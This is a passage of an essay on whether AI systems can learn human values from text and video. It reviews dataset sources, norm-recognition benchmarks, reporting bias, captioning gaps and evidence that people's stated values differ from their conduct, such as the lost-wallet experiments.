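Researchers usually find YouTube videos by searching for keywords, or by starting from well-known channels and following the site's recommendations. McGrady and colleagues say that these methods generally collect too much popular content. On TikTok, the easiest way to get data is to search by hashtag, which returns the most-viewed videos first, as *The Invasion of Ukraine Viewed through TikTok* (2023) points out. Other collections exclude most languages. *YouNiverse* (2020), for example, describes 72.9 million videos, all from the English-language part of YouTube. Researchers built these collections to study the platforms, not to train models, but a developer using the same tools would run into the same biases.

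### Where video datasets come from

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence about training data. It audited 3,916 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. Most were text datasets for post-training, but 104 were video datasets, with a total of 1.13 million hours of footage. YouTube supplied 71 per cent of the video data, far more than films or stock footage. If YouTube lacks footage of some part of life, most video datasets will probably lack it too. Synthetic video, which does not record anyone's life, is also growing. One dataset from 2024 added nearly 7 million machine-generated clips.

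Longpre and colleagues also recorded where the organizations behind each dataset are headquartered. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly countries contribute, with 0 meaning that all contribute equally and values near 1 meaning that a single country contributes almost everything. It was 0.74 for video, 0.86 for speech and 0.92 for text. Video is the least concentrated of the three, but North American and European organizations still account for 60 per cent of its hours, and African and South American ones for less than 0.2 per cent. Although the number of countries involved has risen steadily since 2013, the Gini coefficients have not changed significantly. The one for video has fallen slightly.

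These figures show who makes datasets, which is weak evidence about who appears in them. A Californian university can build a dataset from Hindi home videos, for example. The audit also covers only public datasets. The companies behind recent video generators often don't document their sources, so outsiders can't say with any confidence whose lives are in the training data.

Some developers use only the speech in videos. McGrady and colleagues cite a 2024 *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Google, short of text for their language models, had turned to YouTube, and that OpenAI had built its Whisper software to transcribe videos in bulk. Transcripts lose video's main advantage over text, which is that it shows how people behave. A transcript of a family dinner preserves the conversation but, like most captions, omits who serves whom and who eats last.

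### Filming ordinary life on purpose

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recruiting people to wear cameras. The main attempt is *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built at Facebook and 13 universities. In 74 cities across nine countries, 931 people wore head-mounted cameras for one to ten hours at a time. They recorded 3,670 hours, an average of about four hours each.

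The teams found participants through word of mouth, advertisements and community notice boards. Some teams sought out bakers, carpenters and mechanics because their work is visually interesting. The researchers consulted a US government survey of how Americans spend their time to decide which activities the dataset should cover, then recruited people whose ordinary days would include those activities. Participants mostly went about their day as usual, apart from some arranged social sessions.

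Footage from wearable cameras improves on uploaded video because nobody has to judge a moment worth filming, and a carer who never has time to post could still take part. But Grauman and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Wearers mostly lived in cities or college towns. Because of the pandemic, the footage shows plenty of cooking, cleaning and crafts but few large public events. Batteries ran out before the end of the day, so the footage favours the more active parts of the day.

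Privacy rules also limit what Ego4D includes. The teams generally avoided sensitive places and activities, and wearers could review their footage and delete parts of it. These rules are reasonable, but they probably exclude the most intimate parts of caring for a parent, which embarrassment also keeps out of family videos. Only 2,535 of Ego4D's hours have sound, and only 612 include faces that people agreed to leave unblurred. Russell's argument for learning from behaviour relies on evidence of how other people react, much of which is in their faces and voices.

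*Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026), a survey of research up to July 2026, compares Ego4D with four other widely used first-person datasets.

| Dataset | Footage | People | Places | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 hours | 931 | 74 cities in 9 countries | Daily life |
| Ego-Exo4D | 1,286 hours | 740 | 13 cities | Skilled activities, such as sport, dance and cooking |
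| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 hours | 37 | 4 cities | Kitchen work |
| Charades-Ego | 69 hours | 112 | Homes worldwide | Scripted household activities |
| H2O | 571,645 frames | 4 | Laboratory | Handling objects |

Zamani and Ziaeetabar warn that models trained on Western, kitchen-heavy footage with English narration may do worse in other cultures and activities. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not a measured result. "Western" describes EPIC-KITCHENS better than Ego4D, whose partners included universities in India, Japan, Singapore and Colombia. Narration is a separate problem because paid workers at two sites in Africa wrote the descriptions of what Ego4D's camera wearers were doing. A model trained on the footage and text together therefore learns about the wearers' conduct through a different group's descriptions.

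### Recognizing norms in video

Two recent benchmarks test whether models understand the norms that apply in a video. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) contains 1,853 questions about what the camera wearer should do next, based on 1,077 clips from Ego4D. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The model chooses the most appropriate of five actions, then the best justification for it. In a further task, it selects every sensible action.

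The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for humans. Without the video it scored 22.1 per cent, slightly below the 25.3 per cent it would have got by always choosing the same option. That score is low partly because the researchers had removed questions that models could answer without seeing anything. When they reviewed the models' reasoning on 100 tasks, they found that more than 70 per cent of the errors came from poor reasoning about norms, such as prioritising the wrong one, and less than 25 per cent from misperceiving the scene.

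All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. The benchmark also reveals little about culture, even though its clips come from several countries. Each question has a single best answer, which two people checked, and the researchers settled any disagreements. A model could do well by learning the checkers' consensus, even if people where the clip was filmed would have chosen differently.

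*VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared two cultures using 15-second clips from four American television shows, including *Friends* and *Suits*, and four Chinese ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed a norm for each clip, decided whether the characters followed or broke it, and cited evidence from their words and body language. Three annotators with long experience of the culture then reviewed every item, changing 18 to 26 per cent of the entries for the American shows and 42 to 53 per cent for the Chinese ones. This is good evidence that the model described Chinese norms less accurately than American ones, at least on these eight shows.

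The researchers then tested seven smaller open-weight models on the 542 items with enough agreement among annotators. The models did worse on the Chinese clips, particularly at judging whether characters had followed a norm. They were also worse at citing evidence from gestures and expressions than from speech, which is worrying if video is meant to show what people don't say. Larger models did not classify the clips any better.

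The gap between the two countries should be treated with some caution. All three annotators agreed on 54 per cent of the American items but only 14 per cent of the Chinese ones, and all three differed on 41 per cent of the Chinese items. Gemini's weaker first drafts for the Chinese clips may explain some of this, since three people correcting a bad description are likely to correct it in different ways. The Chinese clips may also have been harder to judge. Scripted television is an odd source of norms because comedies need characters to break them. In the final benchmark, characters broke the norm in 36 per cent of the American items and 17 per cent of the Chinese ones. A model that treated these shows as a sample of real life might conclude that Americans break norms about twice as often as Chinese people do.

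Both benchmarks test whether a model can recognize a norm, which is different from learning to value what the norm protects. A model might recognize that a son has failed to greet his father properly and still give respect for parents no weight when it advises someone. There is very little direct evidence about values learned from video. No published experiment appears to have trained otherwise identical models on footage from different populations and then compared their moral judgements, so whether video would teach more representative values than text is still unknown.

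The nearest result is from Rezaei and colleagues, who let a model look up similar EgoNormia examples before it answered. This improved its performance by about 10 per cent on clips it had not seen and by much more on a separate set of robotics videos. But the examples came with answers that people had checked, so the model was getting explicit moral instruction as well as footage.

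## What do people leave unsaid because everyone around them knows it?

Even if every group wrote and filmed in proportion to its numbers, web text and video would still leave out much of what those groups take for granted. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) demonstrated this reporting bias by comparing how often people write about things with how often those things happen.

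Gordon and Van Durme used Google's counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.84 million times and "breathed" only 0.73 million times, although everyone breathes and very few people commit murder. Later papers usually retell this as a finding that the phrase "people murder" is more likely than "people breathe". Gordon and Van Durme also used software that extracts general facts from sentences. It extracted almost a million instances of the fact that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 of the fact that a person may have a spleen.

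### Grice's maxim of quantity

The standard explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. He called this the maxim of quantity. Speakers mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two, because the listener already assumes two. Similarly, in a village where every grandmother lives with her family, nobody needs to mention that one does.

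People also choose topics that interest them, and this does not always favour bad news. Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. They suggest that people mention even unsurprising things that they value enough, and that the bias varies by genre, since sports pages and crime reports leave out different things.

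### How the same conduct can look different on paper

A simple formula captures the effect. For any kind of event:

frequency in text ∝ real frequency × chance that someone reports it

Suppose that in two societies, people give up their seat to an old person on the bus 99 times in 100. In both, someone writes about it once in every 1,000 times a passenger stands up. When a passenger stays seated, someone complains online one time in five in the first society and one time in 50 in the second. Assume all the reports are honest.

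| Per 10,000 occasions | First society | Second society |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger stands up | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Reports of standing up | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Passenger stays seated | 100 | 100 |
| Reports of staying seated | 20 | 2 |
| Share of reports that describe a breach | 67% | 17% |

Judging by the written reports, passengers in the first society usually ignore old people and those in the second are mostly considerate, even though both groups behave identically. The second society's reports would look like the first's if its passengers stayed seated about 9 times in 100.

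One society may complain online about rudeness to old people more than another does because more of its people post online, or because they take the norm of respecting the old more seriously. If they take the norm more seriously, their complaints can make their society look ruder than the other, even though it cares more about the old.

We could easily make the correction if we knew the reporting rates, because the odds of a breach in the text are the real odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rates. That ratio is 200 in the first society and 20 in the second. But we can't work out this ratio from the text, and it can be very large. For the United States in 2006, Gordon and Van Durme list 83 plane crashes and 4.3 million car crashes. Phrases such as "plane crash" appeared about 604,000 times in the web text, and the equivalent phrases for cars appeared 1.75 million times. That is roughly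 7,300 mentions per plane crash and 0.4 per car crash, a ratio of about 18,000, which is far higher than 200. The figure is rough because the text also covers other years and countries.

A machine can still learn from skewed reports, because a complaint about a passenger who stayed seated also shows that people disapprove. Russell hopes machines will find this evidence in the written record. Reporting bias may therefore mislead a model more about how often people break a norm than about whether the norm exists. A model is most likely to miss tacit norms that people follow so reliably that nobody has a breach to complain about. Quixote, which rewards an agent according to how many stories mention an event, would give no reward for a step that every storyteller left out as too obvious.

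### Early tests with colours and everyday actions

The first experiments on whether language models inherit reporting bias used simple facts. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" appeared 332 per cent more often than "yellow banana". Writers named a colour least often for objects with only one usual colour, such as carrots. On average, a colour word came before 5.6 per cent of mentions of these objects, compared with 20.3 per cent for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

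The models' colour estimates had an average correlation of 0.63 with the text but only 0.40 to 0.43 with the workers' ratings. Training on pictures helped somewhat. When Paik and colleagues trained a small add-on to read colours out of each model, the best results were 0.64 for CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and 0.55 for a text-only model.

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared language models' estimates with statistics on how often Americans do various things in a lifetime. The models improved on raw word counts for some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, but did worse on others, such as breathing. Text already overstates how often rare events such as dying happen, and the models overstated it further. In one of GPT-2's continuations of a story about a man with a parking ticket, the man is arrested.

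All of these models are at least five years old, so their errors are weak evidence about current systems. But those errors do show that a model can reproduce a gap in its training text and sometimes widen it.

### What captions leave out

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested the common hope that enough data will solve this problem, using models that learn from images and captions. They predicted from Grice's maxims that captions would rarely mention number, position, time or absence. Someone who photographs a cat and a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog", because adding that the cat is on the left would suggest that its position matters. People also rarely mention animals that aren't in the photo.

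The researchers searched several caption collections for keywords, then read samples of 100 matches to discard false hits such as "jeans under $25". One collection was LAION, an open set of about two billion images with captions from web pages. The keyword lists were short, with only four phrases for position, so the estimated shares of captions are rough. For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent of LAION's captions.

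The researchers then tested each skill by asking models questions about pictures. The table shows the estimated share of LAION captions that convey each kind of information, and the scores of OpenCLIP models trained on LAION.

| Skill | Share of LAION captions | OpenCLIP score | Best closed model of 2024 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 26–31% | 98.5% | 25% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 12–13% | 65% | 25% |
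| Before and after | 0.2% | 52–59% | 97% | 50% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 43–64% | 92% | 11% |

Humans scored an estimated 100 per cent on all four, based on pairs of expert annotators. Open-source models scored 54 points lower on average. OpenCLIP did worse than chance on negation because it ignored the word "not". It did best on counting, the skill captions mention most, although the counting pictures came from its own training data.

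Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in size and amount of training data. Increasing either did not improve scores on position or time, and barely improved scores on negation. Counting scores improved, but the trend suggested that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The researchers argue that scale cannot remove the bias because people's captioning habits stay the same however many captions a developer collects.

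That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, which comes from a single family of models. In the same paper, a larger version of another model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 62 per cent on position, and the smaller one scored 38 per cent. The best closed models of 2024 scored above 90 per cent on everything except negation, and newer ones may do better. Their developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether scale or deliberately collected data made the difference. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their trends might not hold at much larger scales.

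Kamath and colleagues' test of other languages is weaker. It used one small OpenCLIP model whose training data included foreign captions translated into English. The model did worse than its English-only counterpart on three skills and slightly better on negation. They infer that speakers of all languages omit this information, but results from one model can't establish that, and translation may have changed what the captions conveyed. They also cite earlier research that found speakers of different languages mentioned different things about the same picture.

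### Asking for what people omit

The most encouraging result is that people mentioned more of what usually goes unsaid when instructions asked for it. Kamath and colleagues paid workers to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. With the instructions from COCO, an older caption collection, 2 captions in 100 conveyed negation and 2 conveyed time. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, those numbers rose to 52 and 44. COCO had told its workers not to describe the past or future, which explains part of the rise for time. But the other two sets of instructions had no such ban, and they produced only 0 and 1 captions about time.

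Workers writing captions supplied what the instructions asked for and little else. When asked for counts and positions, they gave more of both but said no more about time. When the researchers required at least 50 words per caption, workers mentioned counts and positions about twice as often, but none of the 50 captions conveyed negation or time.

It is less clear whether better captions make much better models. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a large training set with their own instructions, so they used existing counting questions to imitate one. Further training on 26,000 examples, 39 per cent of them involving counting, raised LLaVA-1.5's counting score from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. The same number of ordinary examples raised it to 50.7 per cent, so the extra counting data added 3.7 points.

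### From counting to norms

None of these experiments tested norms or values, so applying their results to values is an inference. It is plausible because Grice's explanation applies equally to customs and to the number of people in a photograph. But people care much more about how others behave than about how many spectators were at a game. Parents correct their children, preachers give sermons, and relatives argue about who should look after whom. People may therefore state norms much more often than they mention how many things are in a picture.

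A direct test would compare how often people keep a norm, how often they write about it, and how often a model predicts they will keep it. The closest example in Gordon and Van Durme's counts is punctuality. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time" in the web text, but "was late" also occurs in sentences about the time of night. Their fact-extracting software, which looked for statements about people, found lateness 31,168 times and punctuality 14 times, though its filters can distort the counts further. Neither comparison includes how often people are actually late, so the counts fit the idea that text over-reports breaches but can't show by how much.

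EgoNormia, the video benchmark, directly tests how well models reason about norms. They reason poorly, and a shortage of stated norms in their training data could be one cause, but EgoNormia did not examine that data.

### How much of the obvious models recover

The main reply to worries about reporting bias is that large corpora contain more statements of the obvious than researchers expected. In 2020, a language model called T5 took the lead on WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences that common sense should resolve. In one, a man always visits his friend, who never visits him, because one of their homes is smaller. The model has to decide whose home is smaller.

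In *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020) question researchers' long-held assumption that common sense is hard for machines because it is tacit and so never appears in text. They suggest that someone may have written about trying to fit a tuba in a backpack, even though it seems too obvious to say that a tuba is usually too big.

Lin and colleagues' own results allow a less hopeful reading. Before any training on WinoGrande, T5 chose correctly at most about 61 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. After training on the largest set of examples, it reached 85 per cent. The examples may have brought out knowledge T5 already had, or taught it quirks of the benchmark. Lin and colleagues accept that WinoGrande may still contain clues unrelated to common sense.

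Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues avoided this problem in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022, revised 2023) by testing models without further training. They checked whether each of five models, the newest from 2023, gave a plausible sentence a higher probability than an implausible version of it. When the implausible event was impossible, such as a laptop buying a teacher instead of a teacher buying a laptop, the models scored 96 per cent on average. When it was merely unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, they averaged 78 per cent, while people scored 95. Larger models did better, and the largest reached 84 per cent.

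Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one possible explanation for this pattern, since writers describe plenty of unlikely events but almost no impossible ones. The models were also sensitive to features unrelated to plausibility, such as word frequency.

Some of the errors involved social roles. Three of the five models failed to rate a principal scolding a child as more probable than a child scolding a principal. Four failed to rate a craftsman teaching a trainee as more probable than the reverse, although people's ratings were clear in both cases. A child scolding a principal makes a better story, which may be why the models gave it a relatively high probability. But these are only two items, and they test the probability of a sentence, not the answer to a question. A current chatbot would very likely answer correctly if asked who normally scolds whom.

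Models can also recover unstated facts from what a sentence presupposes. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. A complaint about not having slept for days implies that people normally sleep every day, and Gordon and Schubert used simple textual patterns to estimate how often ordinary events happen. Sentences can presuppose norms too. "Even her own son wouldn't take her in" implies that sons are expected to take in their mothers, and an apology for being late implies that people should be on time.

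Language models in 2020 were poor at using such clues. When Shwartz and Choi tried to help them predict outcomes with statements of the form "yet, surprisingly, this did not happen", accuracy usually fell. The models associated onions with watering eyes but often missed the "not". Newer models handle language far better, so they can probably recover many common norms of societies that produce a lot of text.

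### Norms that are harder to recover

A model can recover a norm this way only if some text hints at it. Suppose that one document in a thousand contains a clue to a particular norm. The 1.33 billion documents that Al Ghussin and colleagues labelled as British English would contain over a million such clues. The 546 Chichewa documents that they could place in Malawi would probably contain one or none. A model could still learn the norm from Malawians who write in English, but that would depend on what they chose to explain in English.

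People mostly explain their norms to those who don't know them, such as children, immigrants and new employees. An American university may write a guide telling foreign students how to address a professor, which American students learn by imitation. A community that seldom writes for outsiders has less reason to write such a guide, and its members can leave the norm out when they write to one another.

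Outsiders who describe a community also leave out what seems obvious to them. A visitor to a district where families care for their old people at home might write that daughters-in-law eat last, but not that neighbours cook for anyone who is ill, because neighbours do that where the visitor comes from. A model trained mainly on visitors' accounts would represent the district as more different from other places than it is, and omit much of what they have in common.

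Asking members of the community may not be enough. The workers in Kamath and colleagues' experiment could mention absence and time as soon as someone asked, but the researchers knew what to ask for. Someone who writes questions about an unfamiliar community may not know that a particular norm exists, and the community's members may not think of it as a norm if they have never seen anyone behave differently.

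Practical know-how is even harder to put into words. A woman who has cared for her father-in-law for years may know how to turn him in bed without hurting or humiliating him, but be unable to explain how. Gordon and Van Durme note that people learn some things through physical contact with the world and never state them, and they suggest that machines could learn about many everyday actions by sampling video. Footage could show where the woman puts her hands and when she looks away. But families seldom film that kind of care, and if one did, the caption might not mention what she was doing.

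## How far do the values people state differ from the ones they act on?

Even norms that people state can mislead a machine, because people don't always act on what they say. Psychologists often trace research on this gap to the sociologist Richard LaPiere, who toured the United States in the early 1930s with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was open at the time, and he expected many hotels and restaurants to turn them away. Only one of 251 did. Six months later he wrote to all of them, asking whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

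The study has serious flaws. An owner who never met the couple may have answered the letter, rather than the clerk or waitress who had served them. Half the businesses didn't answer. The letter also asked about a racial category, whereas the clerk had faced two polite, well-dressed people who spoke good English and were usually travelling with a white professor. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study*, a 2010 commentary, points out that nobody can repeat the study today. American hotels have been legally barred from refusing guests by race since 1964.

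Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that psychologists have misread the result. They define an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so on their account the hotels' true attitudes matched their conduct, and only their questionnaire answers differed. This is partly a dispute about the word "attitude", but LaPiere was also wary of questionnaires. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes his remark that social attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation". Much of the moral talk on the web fits this description. A model trained only on the hotels' letters would have wrongly predicted that they would turn the couple away.

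### How well attitudes predict conduct

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the research and concluded that attitudes hardly predicted behaviour, with correlations rarely above 0.30. Later reviews found stronger correlations. Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995) and found an average of 0.38. If half of a group favoured doing something and half of the group did it, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that 69 per cent of those in favour did it, along with 31 per cent of the rest. A larger review by David Wallace and colleagues in 2005 found an average of 0.41, with weaker correlations when people felt social pressure or thought the behaviour was difficult.

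People's attitudes predict their behavior much better when the question is about that specific behavior. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about contraception in the 1970s, then checked two years later whether they had used the pill. The women's attitude to birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with their use of the pill, compared with 0.57 for their attitude to using the pill during those two years. General attitudes predict how someone behaves across many situations better than they predict a single act.

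This is a problem for learning values from text, because people tend to publish general statements. Many people write online that family comes first, but few say whether they will drive their mother to hospital on Tuesday.

### Moral acts in daily life

Researchers have also tried to record moral conduct soon after it happens. For *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014), 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada received signals at five random times a day for three days. Each time, they said whether they had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. They reported at least one such act in about 29 per cent of their responses.

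Religious and non-religious participants did not differ in how likely they were to report moral or immoral acts of their own. Anyone who knew the two groups only from what they publish about morality would probably expect a difference. But participants judged for themselves what counted as immoral, and people with stricter standards may report more lapses for the same behaviour. The study therefore measures how often people think they have acted well or badly, which is closer to conduct than a survey of principles but is not a direct measure of it.

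### Lost wallets in 40 countries

The best cross-country evidence comes from an experiment in which people didn't know anyone was studying them. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (*Civic honesty around the globe*, 2019) had research assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities. Each wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list, the owner's business cards and either no money or the local equivalent of $13.45. The assistant said he had found it around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The researchers then waited 100 days to see whether anyone emailed the owner.

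Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. National averages ranged from 14 to 76 per cent. The researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15, in the United States, Britain and Poland. The reporting rate there rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the small sum and 72 per cent with the large one.

Few people expect this result. When the researchers asked 299 people to predict the American results, the average guesses fell from 73 to 65 to 55 per cent as the amount of money increased. Academic economists did a little better, with guesses of 69, 69 and 66 per cent. If web text repeats the common belief that people become less honest as the sums get larger, a machine trained on it could learn a false view of how people behave, even if the writers are sincere.

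Surveys make it possible to compare this conduct with stated values. *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?* reports that 89 per cent of people in nationally representative samples from the United States, Britain and Poland called it inappropriate to keep a lost wallet. Employees in those countries reported only 61 per cent of the wallets containing $13.45. The employees were not the people surveyed, so the 28-point difference is not the share of people who are hypocrites. The unreported wallets also include any that an employee put in a drawer and forgot. As Scientific American notes, the experiment did not test passers-by who find a wallet on the street.

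Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared wallet-reporting rates with countries' answers to widely used survey questions. The table shows how many percentage points the reporting rate rose for each standard-deviation increase in a survey measure.

| Survey measure | Change in wallets reported |
|---|---|
| Belief that a stranger would return a small lost item | +10.7 points |
| Choosing tolerance and respect as important for children to learn | +10.2 points |
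| Belief that most people can be trusted | +9.5 points |
| Putting universal values above loyalty to one's group | +6.8 points |
| Disapproval of bribes, fare-dodging and false benefit claims | +6.4 points |
| Own willingness to return favours or give to good causes | No clear relation |

Across 30 countries, answers to the World Values Survey question about trusting most people had a correlation of 0.58 with how often people reported lost wallets, or 0.69 after correction for measurement error. So the surveys that researchers use to test language models contain information about conduct. But people's descriptions of their own generosity did not predict reporting rates, and disapproval of cheating predicted them less well than beliefs about strangers did. Because these comparisons use national averages, they can't show whether individuals who express more trust are more likely to return wallets.

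Local habits also affect what counts as honest conduct. According to *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), researchers who repeated the lost-wallet experiment in China found more honesty by counting the wallets they could recover than the original study had found by counting emails. They linked the result to collectivism, but Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn replied that a mistake in the regressions had produced this link. Counting emails may still have been a poor way to measure honesty in China. In *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms*, Hung and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese participants were much more likely to label their belongings with a WeChat contact than an email address. Someone who kept a wallet safe until its owner came back, without emailing them, would look dishonest in the original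 data.

### What people write for an audience

Publishing adds further distortions. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite research that checked survey answers against official records and found that people exaggerate how often they vote or give to charity. People who post under their own names have more reason to look good than survey respondents do, because friends and employers may read their posts.

*Don't Let Facebook Make You Miserable* (2017), by the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, compares how people complete the phrase "my husband is" on social media and in Google searches. The most common completions on social media included "the best" and "amazing", while those in searches included "a jerk" and "annoying". The searches may overstate unhappiness in marriage, since people with nothing to complain about have little reason to search. But a training set built from public pages includes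 only the social media posts.

People write much less flatteringly about others than about themselves. In *Moral outrage in the digital age* (2017), the psychologist Molly Crockett reanalysed Hofmann and colleagues' data and found that people were more likely to learn about immoral acts online than in person or from newspapers, television and radio. Other users may reward writers for outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who got more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet tended to express more outrage later.

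It is less certain that outrage generally spreads further than other content. Brady and colleagues found that each additional moral and emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets, but Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) later found that this result did not hold reliably in other collections of tweets.

Readers also overestimate how angry writers are. In a 2023 study, Brady and colleagues contacted people shortly after they had tweeted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. People who read the tweets judged the writers to be more outraged than the writers said they were. Like those readers, a model trained on the tweets has access only to the words.

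In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024), Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel argue that a small number of very active people with extreme opinions produce most of what everyone sees on social media, so users come to believe that the norms around them are more extreme than they are. They cite a finding that 10 per cent of American Twitter users produced 97 per cent of tweets about national politics. A corpus could therefore make its writers seem better than they are and the people they write about seem worse.

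### What people do for a camera

Footage of real conduct would avoid some of this, but much of the conduct shown on video is acted, and this is hard to detect. In Russell's example, an actor withdraws money from a cash machine. An onlooker could tell he was acting only from the repeated withdrawals and the camera crew. The finished film would show neither, so a machine that learned from it would see only a man taking out money.

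Unlike most fiction, staged footage is often unlabelled, and it can show the opposite of what happened. In 2021, YouTube said it would ban videos of fake animal rescues, in which people put an animal in danger to film themselves saving it. A machine that treated such a video as genuine would count cruelty as kindness.

Fiction also misrepresents how often events happen. In the 1970s, the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues found that more than half the leading characters in American prime-time drama were involved in violence. In the same decade, police recorded roughly one violent crime a year for every 200 to 300 Americans. This resembles reporting bias, except that scriptwriters are not limited to real events.

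The evidence on whether people behave better on camera is mixed. In the wallet experiment, security cameras did not explain why employees were more likely to report wallets that contained money. But people get used to a camera on the ceiling, and it is probably harder to ignore a relative filming on a phone for the whole family to watch.

### Nine hundred say it, six hundred do it

Suppose 900 of 1,000 people say found money must be returned, and 600 of the 1,000 return it when they find some. If the statements come from web text and the behavior from video, nobody can match each person's statement to their behavior. The number who break their own rule could be anywhere from 300, if everyone who returned the money had said it must be returned, to 400, if everyone who kept it had said so.

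Suppose a much better record links each person's words to their conduct. In it, 600 people state the value and act on it, 300 state it but keep the money, and 100 do neither. At least three explanations fit those 300 people equally well.

| Explanation | How many of the 1,000 value returning money | What the 300 might say in private | What the 300 might do once they have enough money |
|---|---|---|---|
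| Weakness of will | 900 | That they regret it | Still give in to temptation |
| Insincere speech | 600 | That only a fool would return it | Keep it |
| Poverty | 900, but 300 of them put feeding their children first | That they had no choice | Return it |

Some algebra shows why more data of the same kind does not help. Let *v* be the share of people who value returning money. Let *s* and *r* be the chances that such a person says so and returns it, and *s′* and *r′* the same chances for everyone else:

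share who say it = *vs* + (1 − *v*)*s′*

share who return it = *vr* + (1 − *v*)*r′*

Text gives the first share, 0.9, and footage gives the second, 0.6, so we have two equations with five unknowns. Weakness of will fits both equations if *v* = 0.9, *s* = 1, *r* = 2/3 and *s′* = *r′* = 0. Insincere speech fits if *v* = 0.6, *s* = 1, *r* = 1, *s′* = 0.75 and *r′* = 0. Poverty fits with the same numbers as weakness of will, but calls for different help. A machine designed to serve these people might help the weak-willed resist temptation and make sure the poor had enough to eat.

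More text or footage would only give more precise measurements of what people say (0.9) and what they do (0.6). To infer values from either, a machine has to assume something about how people turn values into words and actions. It will conclude that 600 people value returning money above keeping it if it assumes that people always do what they value most, but that 900 value returning it if it assumes that people always mean what they say.

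Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the same behaviour can come from a rational person with one set of preferences or an irrational person with quite different ones. We can't tell which by choosing the simplest explanation, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one.

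Evidence of how conduct changes with the stakes could also separate the explanations. Cohn and colleagues left the key out of some wallets, which made employees 9.2 percentage points less likely to report them. The key was useful only to the owner, so the difference suggests that some employees cared about sparing the owner trouble. The researchers could infer this because they changed only the key. Footage of people who happen to find wallets would rarely allow such a controlled comparison.

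The reasons people give for their actions also help show what they value, particularly if they gave them before anyone accused them of anything. So does regret, especially when people give something up to make amends. Someone who takes money and posts it back a month later with an apology probably meant it when they said that taking it was wrong. It also helps to know whether people still stand by what they did once they have calmed down and heard the other side. The web contains a fair amount of this evidence, on forums where people describe what they did and ask whether they were wrong. But the writers choose what to include, and confessions that will win sympathy are easier to post.

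### Conduct or considered judgement

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, from 1938, infers what people want from what they choose. This is attractive because choosing one thing means giving up another, whereas praising honesty requires no sacrifice. The best objection is that choices also depend on what people believe, what they can afford and what they can't resist. A smoker who has tried to quit five times still buys cigarettes every day. His purchases alone don't distinguish him from a man who is happy to smoke, and someone who wanted to help him would need to know whether he wanted to quit.

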